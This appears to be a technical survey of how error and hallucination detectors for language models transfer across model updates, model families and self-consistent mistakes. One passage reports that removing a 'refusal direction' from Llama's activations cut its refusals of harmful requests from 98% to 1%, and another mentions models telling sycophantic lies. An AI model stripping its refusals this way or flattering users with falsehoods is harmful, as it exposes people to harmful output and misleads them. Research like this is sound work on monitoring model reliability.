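The base model's probe ranged from 2.3 points worse to 4.7 points better than the tuned model's own. On average it was 0.6 points better for Llama and 1.9 for Mistral. On a version of Llama with instruction tuning only, the differences ran from −0.4 to +2.2 points. Some of this is noise. The animal set has only 164 statements, so 2.3 points is about four of them. A model's own probe can do worse because neither probe had trained on the test subject, and each probe is a difference between averages, which isn't fitted to maximise accuracy on any data.

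The base model's direction also still affects the tuned model's answers. Adding it to the activations while the tuned model judged statements shifted the answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as far as adding the tuned model's own direction did.

Refusal directions, by contrast, transferred poorly from the base model to the tuned one. Du and colleagues found a "refusal direction" in each model by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing the tuned Llama's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Developers use post-training to change how a model handles harmful requests, but they have little reason to change how it represents facts such as the location of Paris. A detector probably transfers less well when it depends on behaviour that post-training was meant to change.

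Short true or false statements allow a clean comparison between a base model and its tuned version, because both read the same text and the labels never change. But a detector in use has to judge answers the model wrote itself, and a tuned model writes different answers from its base model and makes different mistakes. Probes trained on facts have also detected sycophantic lies less well in chat models than in base models. Du and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the probes' probabilities stayed calibrated. They also dropped an instruction-tuned version of Mistral because its results were close to guessing. That is reasonable for comparing two probes, but a developer would need to know if an updated model gave similar results.

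### Across stages of reinforcement learning

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested transfer on a model's own answers in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths with GRPO for 120 steps, generating eight answers to each of 256 problems at every step. They reused GRPO's right-or-wrong rewards to train a "companion", a small separate network that uses the final-layer activations of a finished answer to estimate whether the answer is right.

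They saved the model at steps 40, 80 and 120, then tested companions trained up to one of these steps on the model saved at another. Averaged over five maths tests, AUROC was between 0.869 and 0.893 and ECE between 0.092 and 0.119. The companion trained up to step 120 had an AUROC of 0.896 and an ECE of 0.096 on the model from step 120, so moving between stages reduced performance very little. Even a companion trained only up to step 10 had an AUROC of 0.868 on the model from step 40.

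This test is easier than it sounds, because a companion trained up to step 120 has also trained on answers from the first 40 steps. Only the transfers to later steps involve an unfamiliar version of the model. The model also didn't change much between steps 40 and 120. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 47% on AIME 2024 and stayed at about 86% on the easier MATH-500.

Answers from older versions of the model were worth keeping as training data. The team trained another companion of the same design on the same number of answers, all sampled from the final model. It did slightly worse on that model than the companion trained alongside the model, with an AUROC of 0.872 and an ECE of 0.120. The gap in AUROC was wider on factual questions, which neither companion had trained on: the new companion scored 0.667 and the earlier one 0.726. Ni and colleagues suggest that older versions help reduce overconfidence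 because they make more mistakes and so provide more examples of wrong answers, though the two sets of training answers also differed in other ways.

Ni and colleagues also applied the companion to models trained separately from the same Qwen3-8B with DCPO or RLCR, two of the methods that teach a model to state its confidence. On the DCPO models, the companion improved on the stated confidence in both ECE and AUROC at all three steps. On the RLCR models, it did so at step 40, but later results were mixed. They think this is probably because RLCR trains the model to reason about its uncertainty, which shifts its activations further. However, the RLCR model's stated confidence also improved a lot, with its ECE falling from 0.315 at step 40 to 0.097 at step 80, which may be why the companion no longer consistently outperformed it.

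### Why probes fail on unrelated models

Transfer between models from different makers is far worse. In a pilot study for *CHORD* (2026), Deng, Fang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B (Meta), Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) and Ministral 3 8B (Mistral). All three have activations of the same length, so a probe trained on one can run on the others without conversion. The team trained three kinds of probe, including SAPLMA, on answers to trivia, maths, code and other tasks. Each worked well on the model it was trained on but fell close to chance on the other two. In a related test on five pairs of models, detectors that read raw activations had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52.

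Detectors did worse on a new model than on a new task. Four ordinary detectors averaged 0.64 to 0.68 when Deng and colleagues kept the model fixed and tested on a benchmark left out of training. The same detectors averaged 0.50 to 0.52 when they left out a whole model family instead. The training sets also differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests the detectors had learned a real signal that didn't carry over to other models.

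The explanation is that the individual dimensions of activation space have no fixed meaning. Suppose someone rotated all of a model's activations by a matrix $R$, and adjusted the weights that produce them to match. If the weights that read the activations change from $W$ to $WR^{\top}$, the next step of the computation gets exactly what it got before:

$$(WR^{\top})(R\mathbf{h}) = W\mathbf{h}$$

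Two models can produce identical text from different activations. Training does little to favor one set of activations over another, so which set a model ends up with depends largely on the random weights that pretraining starts from. A direction that tracks truth in one model is therefore more or less random in another model trained from different starting weights. It is almost orthogonal to the second model's own truth direction, so a probe reused on that model performs close to chance.

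Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so the resulting model's internal representations keep the base model's coordinates. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, trained a probe on each attention head and used the probe's accuracy as the head's score. Scores for the chat model Vicuna-7B correlated at 0.51 to 0.64 with those of two descendants that can also read images, even with different test data, but at only 0.04 to 0.08 with those of the unrelated Mistral-7B. Attention weights also differed by only about 0.03 on average within the family, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

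This supports the explanation only indirectly. Choi and colleagues trained new probes for every model, so their result means the same heads stay informative, but an old probe could still make wrong predictions from them. The numbering of heads is also arbitrary, so two unrelated models could have the same number of useful heads and still show no correlation.

### How an alignment map repairs a probe

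A small example shows both the failure and the repair. Model A represents each answer with two numbers, the first for whether it is right and the second for its length. Model B represents the same answers rotated by 90 degrees. The probe, trained on A, simply reads the first number:

| Answer | Activation in A | Activation in B | Probe's score on A | Probe's score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, long | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | 1 | −2 |
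| Right, short | (1, −2) | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, long | (−1, 2) | (−2, −1) | −1 | −2 |
| Wrong, short | (−1, −2) | (2, −1) | −1 | 2 |

The probe's AUROC is 1.0 on A but 0.5, no better than chance, on B, where it sorts the answers by length. Its probabilities don't reveal this failure, since after applying $\sigma$ they are more extreme on B (88% and 12%) than on A (73% and 27%).

To repair it, take the two right answers and look for a matrix $M$ that turns their activations in B into their activations in A. Two pairs are enough to fix its four entries:

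$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The same matrix maps the two wrong answers to the correct positions, so the probe's AUROC on B returns to 1.0. Fitting $M$ required both models' activations for the same text, but did not use the fact that the answers in that text were right.

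Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B. Their detector compresses an answer's activations into 896 numbers and passes them to a random forest. To move a detector to a new model, they have the new model answer questions, then run the same questions and answers through the old model. Ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, learns to predict the old model's 896 numbers from the new model's. After that, only the new model has to run. These are the AUROCs on the new model:

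| Transfer | Dataset | Detector trained on the new model | Old detector with alignment | Old detector without alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Llama | TruthfulQA | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.637 |
| Qwen to Llama | TyDiQA | 0.825 | 0.773 | 0.488 |
| Llama to Qwen | TruthfulQA | 0.878 | 0.829 | 0.581 |
| Llama to Qwen | TyDiQA | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.444 |

Alignment recovered between 84% and 93% of the loss. The detector could have done this by recognising hard questions, so the team also compared right and wrong answers to the same question. In that comparison, the aligned detector scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than the one trained on the new model.

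The losses without alignment are partly due to the compression, whose axes are computed separately for each model, which adds a second arbitrary change. The method also needs some labels. Sharma and colleagues fitted the map only on questions that the new model got right at least once in ten tries, and finding those questions requires marking its answers. They also fitted and tested each map on the same dataset, so it remains unclear whether a map learned from trivia would align two models' answers about case law.

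### Detectors that avoid the coordinate problem

A rotation leaves distances unchanged, so in the example the two right answers are 4 apart in both models. Deng and colleagues' detector, CHORD, builds on this by measuring how activations at different layers and tokens relate to each other. Its training procedure repeatedly sets one model aside and favours changes that also help on that model. On model families absent from training, CHORD averaged 0.804 over eight models and seven benchmarks, compared with 0.715 for the best of six methods that need no training. But unchanged distances can't fully explain why CHORD works, because it also takes the activations themselves as input, cut into blocks by position, and a rotation would scramble those.

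Token probabilities mean the same thing in every model. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, trained a detector called GURI on the probabilities and text of the ten most likely tokens at each step. The text matters because a model that splits its probability between "big" and "small" is more likely to make a real error than one that splits it between "big" and "huge". They moved GURI between three unrelated models without retraining, and it beat the new model's own token confidence in 17 of 18 transfers. A similar detector that used only the probabilities did so in 7. But when the dataset changed along with the model, GURI was on average no better than token confidence.

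A third option is to have the probe keep reading the same model when the model that writes the answers changes. The observer probes of Rathmayr and colleagues work this way, but they require running a second model on every answer.

### Which updates call for a retest

A newly pretrained model needs a new probe, or a map between its activations and the old model's, even if it keeps its predecessor's name, because the two models represent information in different coordinates. If a developer only trains the existing weights further, the old probe is a sensible starting point. It still needs retesting if the training was meant to change honesty, refusals or the model's response to user approval, or if it taught the model a new way of reasoning.

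The retest should use new answers from the updated model, because old labelled answers contain the old model's mistakes. It should cover the tasks where people rely on the detector. Some questions should pressure the model to say something false, for example by giving it a user who prefers a wrong answer, since simple factual questions would miss the failures that post-training is most likely to cause. Developers should check calibration and the cut-off as well as AUROC, and compare the old probe with a small one trained on the updated model.

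The number of answers in a retest determines how small a loss it can detect. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, a measured AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.06. That is precise enough to detect the collapse between unrelated models, but not a loss of 0.02, like those between stages of reinforcement learning.

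## Wrong answers that the model gives every time

Some errors are hard to detect even when the model, the subject and the language all stay the same. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeats every time it is asked the question in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token, then sampled 15 more answers with moderate randomness (a temperature of 0.5). A separate language model checked whether the answers all meant the same thing. A wrong first answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 samples match its meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

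The test is strict because it counts an error as consistent only if all 15 samples match. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, the chance that all 15 match is $0.95^{15}$, or 46%, so more than half of such errors would count as inconsistent. At 80%, the chance is only 4%. The count also depends on the temperature, since fewer samples would match at a higher temperature.

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. For example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a larger one makes 100 of each, the larger model makes half as many errors, but the share it repeats every time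 rises from 25% to 50%.

Written reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. In all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of questions), the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem matched was higher with reasoning on, typically by about 0.13. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model. Reasoning also made errors rarer, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. Matching still increased on problems that the model got wrong in both modes, so the increase doesn't just reflect a different set of problems.

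A model may have a strong preference for one wrong answer to a question. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated these preferences from some of a model's runs and used them to simulate independent answers. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement among samples when the most common answer was wrong. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. If preferences are the cause, drawing more samples won't expose the error, because every sample comes from the same distribution. The simulation doesn't explain where the preferences come from. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training, but did not test either.

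### Semantic entropy on a repeated error

Suppose a model answers three questions about capital cities, and we sample ten answers to each. Semantic entropy, the spread over their meanings, comes out as follows:

| Question | Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Burkina Faso | 5 Bamako, 3 Ouagadougou, 2 Niamey | −0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.2 ln 0.2 | 1.03 |
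| Capital of Australia | 10 Sydney | −1 ln 1 | 0 |
| Capital of France | 10 Paris | −1 ln 1 | 0 |

The model's most common answer for Burkina Faso is wrong (the capital is Ouagadougou), and the high entropy is a useful warning. The model is also wrong about Australia, whose capital is Canberra, but that answer gets the same entropy score as the correct answer about France.

No answer can have an entropy below zero, so a self-consistent error can tie with a right answer but can't look more doubtful than one. If every self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, and so does a share $s$ of the right answers, then

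$$\text{AUROC} = 0 \times (1-s) + \tfrac{1}{2}s = \tfrac{s}{2}$$

This can't exceed 0.5. With $s = 0.92$ it is 0.46, which is what semantic entropy scored on self-consistent errors when Tan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. Two of their eight results were slightly above 0.5, probably because they drew new samples to calculate the entropy and a few of these disagreed.

The failure follows almost entirely from the definition of semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch "confabulations", errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a model that names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others. They explicitly excluded answers that are consistently wrong because the training data contained a misconception.

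Results in *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) imply that when all of Qwen3-8B's sampled answers to a question agreed, they were wrong about 25% of the time on trivia and 44% of the time on a set of Chinese factual questions. For a model from Baidu, the figures were about 14% and 23%. A user who had learned from trivia how far to trust a unanimous answer would trust it too much on the Chinese questions.

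### How other detectors cope

Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of detector, with the probe trained in two ways. Each test used either self-consistent or inconsistent errors, in equal numbers, along with right answers. The averages cover four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on both datasets:

| Detector | Llama on SciQ, inconsistent | Llama on SciQ, self-consistent | Average, inconsistent | Average, self-consistent |
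|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The drop for token probability also follows partly from the definition, since a model that always gives the same answer usually gives it a high probability. The definition doesn't force P(True) or the probes to do worse, so their lower scores suggest that self-consistent errors look more like right answers, both when the model judges them and in its activations. But the probes are still well above chance, so the activations contain some information that repeated sampling misses.

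Probes also transfer less well on these errors. Training a probe on the other dataset instead of the target dataset lowered the average AUROC by 0.02 on inconsistent errors and by 0.06 on self-consistent ones. An ordinary probe might lose more, because these probes were trained and tested on the same kind of error.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difference on trivia. Many of Qwen3-4B's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, but a probe on the question's activations gave them different risk scores, often higher for the wrong ones. Overall, the probe scored higher than semantic entropy for Qwen (0.888 against 0.844) and lower for a small Llama model (0.813 against 0.884). Combining the two generally worked better than using either alone. For a Mistral model on biomedical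 questions, entropy alone couldn't bring the error rate below 15% without rejecting nearly every answer, because some of the lowest-entropy answers were wrong.

A model's raw scores for the next token, called logits, also help a little in detecting these errors. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so logits of 12 and 7 give the same probabilities as 5 and 0. The semantic energy method uses the logits directly, which preserves their overall level. On questions where all the sampled answers agreed, semantic entropy did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. Semantic energy scored 0.59 to 0.67, which is better but still too weak to rely on.

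### A change in the mix of errors

These results reveal a way for transfer to fail that has nothing to do with unfamiliar inputs. If a share $f$ of the errors is self-consistent, and the right answers keep their usual scores, the overall AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = f\,A_{\text{self-consistent}} + (1-f)\,A_{\text{inconsistent}}$$

Using the scores for Llama on SciQ:

| Share of errors that are self-consistent | Semantic entropy | Probe trained on the other dataset |
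|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The detector handles each kind of error the same way in all three rows, and the model's accuracy could also be the same. A developer could test semantic entropy on a subject where most errors are guesses, get an excellent AUROC, and then use it on a subject full of popular misconceptions, where it does no better than chance. This is a form of concept shift, because an answer with zero entropy now has a different probability of being correct.

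This failure is also easy to miss, because average entropy falls as repeated errors replace varied ones, which would look like an improvement to someone monitoring the scores. Confidence scores trained on agreement have the same weakness.

Even the direction of a signal can change. Althoubi found that a higher answer probability predicted a correct answer from Qwen3-8B when reasoning was off, but could predict a wrong one when reasoning was on.

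### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a natural test because its questions are about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on it, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. Average entropy was close to zero for both right answers (0.06) and wrong ones (0.12), so the model was only slightly less consistent when it was wrong.

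They also compared TruthfulQA with three ordinary datasets, using Qwen2-7B. The activation detector in this test measures whether an answer's activations are closer to the average for right answers or for wrong ones:

| Dataset | P(True) | Activation detector |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.93 | 0.91 |

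On the ordinary datasets, P(True) works about as well as a detector that reads the model's activations, so a developer would have little reason to prefer the detector, which needs access to the model's internals. On TruthfulQA, however, P(True) is no better than guessing. P(True) scored 0.64 in another test of the same model on TruthfulQA, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both results are far below those on the other datasets.

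The activation scores are probably too high, because they come from true and false answers in the dataset rather than answers the model wrote. When Cho and colleagues tried a similar detector on the model's own answers to CommonsenseQA, its AUROC fell from 0.957 to 0.688. They did not run the same test on TruthfulQA because two automatic judges often disagreed on which answers were right.

Writing style may also help the probes. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a classifier that scored 0.731 on TruthfulQA and attributes the score to the true answers being longer and more cautiously worded. Cho and colleagues found that length alone gave only 0.54, and that their probe still scored 0.926 on rephrased answers to new questions. But the rephrasing only added openings such as "The answer is:", so it kept any cautious wording in the original answers.

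A probe trained on misconceptions may not work on other datasets. Probes trained on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on the three ordinary datasets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models, but hardly helped the small GPT-2 models.

### A misread instruction in code

Self-consistent errors occur in code as well as in factual answers. In *Code-MUE*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently a model programs by generating 100 solutions to a task, running them on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Two programs count as similar if they usually produce the same output, even if their code looks different. The entropy calculated from these comparisons runs from 0, when all the programs behave alike, to 1.

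One task asked for the even digits between two numbers. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B consistently wrote programs that returned even integers, including 10 and 12, which aren't single digits. The entropy was 0.0485, indicating that the programs agreed almost completely, but none of them passed the tests. The example in the prompt used the numbers 2 to 8, where both readings give the same result. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had seen many more programs for finding even integers during training.

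They describe such errors as very common among the tasks where entropy was near zero and every program failed. Running the programs made comparing their meanings more reliable, but it couldn't reveal that they all solved the wrong problem.

### Reading a second model's activations

If one model always makes the same mistake, a different model may not. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the question and the finished answer to a second model, called the verifier, and trained another probe on its activations. The final score combines the two probes:

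$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ was chosen using validation data. The verifier reads the answer once and generates no text, so this takes much less compute than sampling answers from both models. The method resembles the observer probes for retrieved documents, except that here the knowledge has to come from the second model itself.

With probes trained on the other dataset, adding the verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.73 to 0.83 for Llama on SciQ, and from 0.75 to 0.83 on average across all models and both datasets. That average is slightly better than the 0.81 for probes trained on the target dataset without the verifier, so on average the verifier made up for the loss from transfer. Adding it to those probes raised their average to 0.86.

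The choice of verifier matters. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B on self-consistent SciQ errors, where its own probe scored 0.825:

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Combined | Weight on the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

Tan and colleagues recommend a larger verifier from a different family. Size seems to matter more than family here, and with the 72B verifier, the best combination did not use the original model at all. Much of the gain may come from the larger models' greater scientific knowledge, but the small Llama verifier also helped a little, even though it was no better at judging answers on its own.

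The method depends on the two models making different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. But this is one pair of models, and Llama probably answered many of those questions correctly. If, for example, it was wrong on 16% of them and gave the same wrong answer as Qwen in 60% of those cases, the overlap would be 9.6%. The overlap can therefore be low even if the models often agree when both are wrong.

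*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often hundreds of models make the same mistakes. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. On questions with three wrong options, models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, which supports choosing a verifier from another family. It was also higher between more accurate models, so replacing both the model and its verifier with better ones may increase the share of errors they have in common.

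How often two models give the same wrong answer varies greatly between pairs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond questions. When at least one model in a pair answered incorrectly, both gave the same wrong answer between 2% and 47% of the time, depending on the pair.

Models agree on wrong answers much more often in some subjects. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

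A verifier's probe might do better than a vote, since it can sometimes detect an error that the verifier itself would make. But Tan and colleagues tested theirs only on trivia and science, so how well it detects misconceptions that both models share is unknown. For Colombian law, the benchmark paper recommends better individual models or answers based on the legal texts, because adding more models to the vote doesn't remove the errors they share.

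## Models trained to predict their own accuracy

Developers can train a model to predict whether it will answer a question correctly, whereas a probe only reads the model's activations and leaves the model unchanged. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and recorded how often it was right. They then added a new output, P(IK), for the probability that "I know" the answer, and trained the whole model to make this output match the share of right answers. The model produces the score after reading the question and before writing anything.

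The ranking learned on trivia carried over well to arithmetic and poorly to guessing the last word of a passage, with two other tasks in between. The AUROC was 0.687 on writing Python functions, compared with 0.881 when the training data included that task. It was 0.624 on GSM8K's maths problems and rose to 0.752 after training on trivia, arithmetic, last words and code together. Larger models transferred better. Calibration was often poor on new tasks. The scores were mostly too low, but they were too high on GSM8K after the broader training.

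P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. A model that had only memorised which trivia topics it was good at couldn't have done this.

A high score might only mean that a question is easy for any model. To check this, the team compared two models of the same size trained on different text. On questions that only model A got right, A's average score was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B got right, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. The scores therefore reflected each model's own knowledge to some extent, but not much.

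### Ten models and five sets of questions

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, looked more closely at what this kind of training teaches. They used ten open models, most of them with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and three sources of multiple-choice questions. Two of the sources came in versions with four and ten options, which made five datasets. They kept whole topics out of training:

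| Questions | Options | Training topics | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 4 or 10 | 11, including law and physics | Computer science, history, philosophy |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 4 | 18, including surgery and pharmacology | Ophthalmology, physiology, skin |
| Arithmetic | 4 or 10 | 8, including easy addition and medium multiplication | Easy multiplication |

The held-out topics made up about a tenth of each dataset. The team chose them so that the models were about as accurate on them as on the training topics.

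With multiple-choice questions there is no need to sample answers, because the model's probabilities for the options are available directly. Yax and colleagues define accuracy on a question as the probability the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ are over the $M$ options, whichever option is correct:

$$\text{Acc} = p_{\text{correct}}, \qquad \text{Con} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log p_i}{\log M}$$

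Consistency is 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when one option has all the probability. It is semantic entropy reversed and rescaled, calculated over the options instead of groups of answers.

The team then put a linear probe on the final layer and trained it together with LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's weights. For question $i$, the probe turns the activations $\mathbf{h}_i$ into a confidence $c_i = \sigma(\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_i)$, and training minimises

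$$\text{Loss} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(c_i - \text{Acc}_i\bigr)^2}$$

$\text{Acc}_i$ is the original model's accuracy, without the adapters. With the adapters on, the model can no longer answer questions, so a system would have to switch them off to get an answer.

Before training, the team asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. On the held-out topics, these percentages had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the probe's confidence had a correlation of 0.73. The correlation improved for every model and dataset.

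The two measurements differ in format as well as training, so part of this gain may come from reading a probe instead of a written percentage. Correlation, like AUROC, doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so 0.73 doesn't show that the confidence was calibrated.

### A question with a confident wrong answer

Suppose a model gives 95% probability to one of four options, and the other three share the remaining 5% equally. Its consistency is 0.82 whether the favoured option is right or wrong. Suppose also that when the model is this sure, its favourite is right 80% of the time. A predictor that sees only how concentrated the probabilities are should then expect an accuracy of

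$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.017 \approx 0.76$$

These are the results for two such questions:

| | Favourite is wrong | Favourite is right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Output consistency | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Confidence based on consistency | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Ideal confidence | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The prediction of 0.76 is reasonable on average. It is only 0.19 too low for most questions of this kind, but 0.75 too high for the question where the model's favourite answer is wrong. If a model is usually right when it is sure, its predictions can therefore correlate well with its actual accuracy by tracking only how consistent its answers are, while missing the errors that users most need to know about.

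A predictor of this kind also should not estimate accuracy below chance. If the model spreads its probability evenly over four options, its accuracy is 25% whichever one is correct. If it favours one option, and the options it favours are correct more often than chance, its expected accuracy is above 25%. A lower estimate would require further information about the correct answer.

### Confidence on medical and arithmetic questions

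The team's results on medical questions look much like what confidence based on consistency would produce. For Qwen3.5-9B on the held-out topics, trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was about right on questions the model answered correctly with high probability, and far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. It never fell below 25%, although the model's accuracy on many questions did.

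The two correlations also show that 0.04 was a weak baseline. If confidence correlates at 0.94 with consistency and at 0.81 with accuracy, then the correlation between consistency and accuracy must be at least

$$0.94 \times 0.81 - \sqrt{(1-0.94^2)(1-0.81^2)} \approx 0.56$$

Consistency is computed directly from the original model's probabilities, without training. Much of the usable signal was therefore already in the model, but the stated percentages did not reflect it.

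Arithmetic gave the opposite result. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, so it was low on questions that the model consistently got wrong. The held-out questions multiplied a number of up to five digits by a single digit, and training had included harder multiplication as well as easy addition and subtraction. The test was therefore much closer to the training data than an ophthalmology test is to training on surgery.

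The other models mostly followed the same pattern. On average, the correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency on the academic and medical datasets, and 0.27 higher on the arithmetic ones.

### Distance from the training data

If similarity to the training questions explains the difference, models trained on arithmetic should lose their advantage on other subjects. Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five datasets:

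| Trained on | Tested on | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic or medical questions | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical questions | All five datasets | −0.13 |

The arithmetic models followed consistency as soon as they left arithmetic. Models trained on academic or medical questions followed it everywhere, including on arithmetic.

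The team also measured how far each of the 38,581 test questions was from its 100 nearest training questions, using a separate model that gives similar texts similar coordinates. For each one, they checked whether confidence was closer to accuracy or to consistency. Confidence moved towards consistency as distance grew, with a correlation of 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

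This measure is harder to interpret than the comparison between datasets. When a model gives each of four options 25%, accuracy is 0.25 and consistency is 0. A predictor that uses only consistency would correctly return 0.25, so by this measure it would appear to follow accuracy. Distance is also hard to separate from subject, because arithmetic questions resemble one another far more than medical ones do.

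The way confidence changed during training gives better evidence. On academic and medical questions, confidence at first followed consistency on both training and held-out topics. With more training, it came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, including those the model reliably got wrong, but it kept following consistency on the held-out topics. The model had learned which training questions it got wrong, which did not help it with new topics. A developer who tested the detector only on its training questions would wrongly conclude that it could catch confident errors on new topics. On arithmetic, confidence followed consistency only very briefly before it began to follow accuracy, on both training and held-out questions.

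### Two signals, or a model that learned arithmetic

Yax and colleagues explain the results with two kinds of self-knowledge. One is knowledge of how concentrated the model's answer probabilities are, which is available for any question. The other is knowledge of how the model performed on similar questions, which an outside observer could also learn by watching it. Because a model has no direct access to the truth, its probabilities will look the same for a falsehood and a fact that it learned equally firmly in pretraining, and only experience with similar questions can distinguish them.

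A comparison by Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, supports the distinction. They trained two predictors of correctness on trivia questions, for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A probe read the model's activations at the end of the question, and a text-based predictor saw only a numerical summary of the question's wording, so it could act only as an outside observer. On new trivia questions, the text-based predictor had the higher AUROC for five of the six models. On other subjects it usually did worse:

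| Test questions | Probe | Text-based predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |

Knowing which questions a model tends to get wrong was useful close to the training data and much less useful elsewhere, as the explanation predicts. But the probe's transfer doesn't prove that it was detecting consistency.

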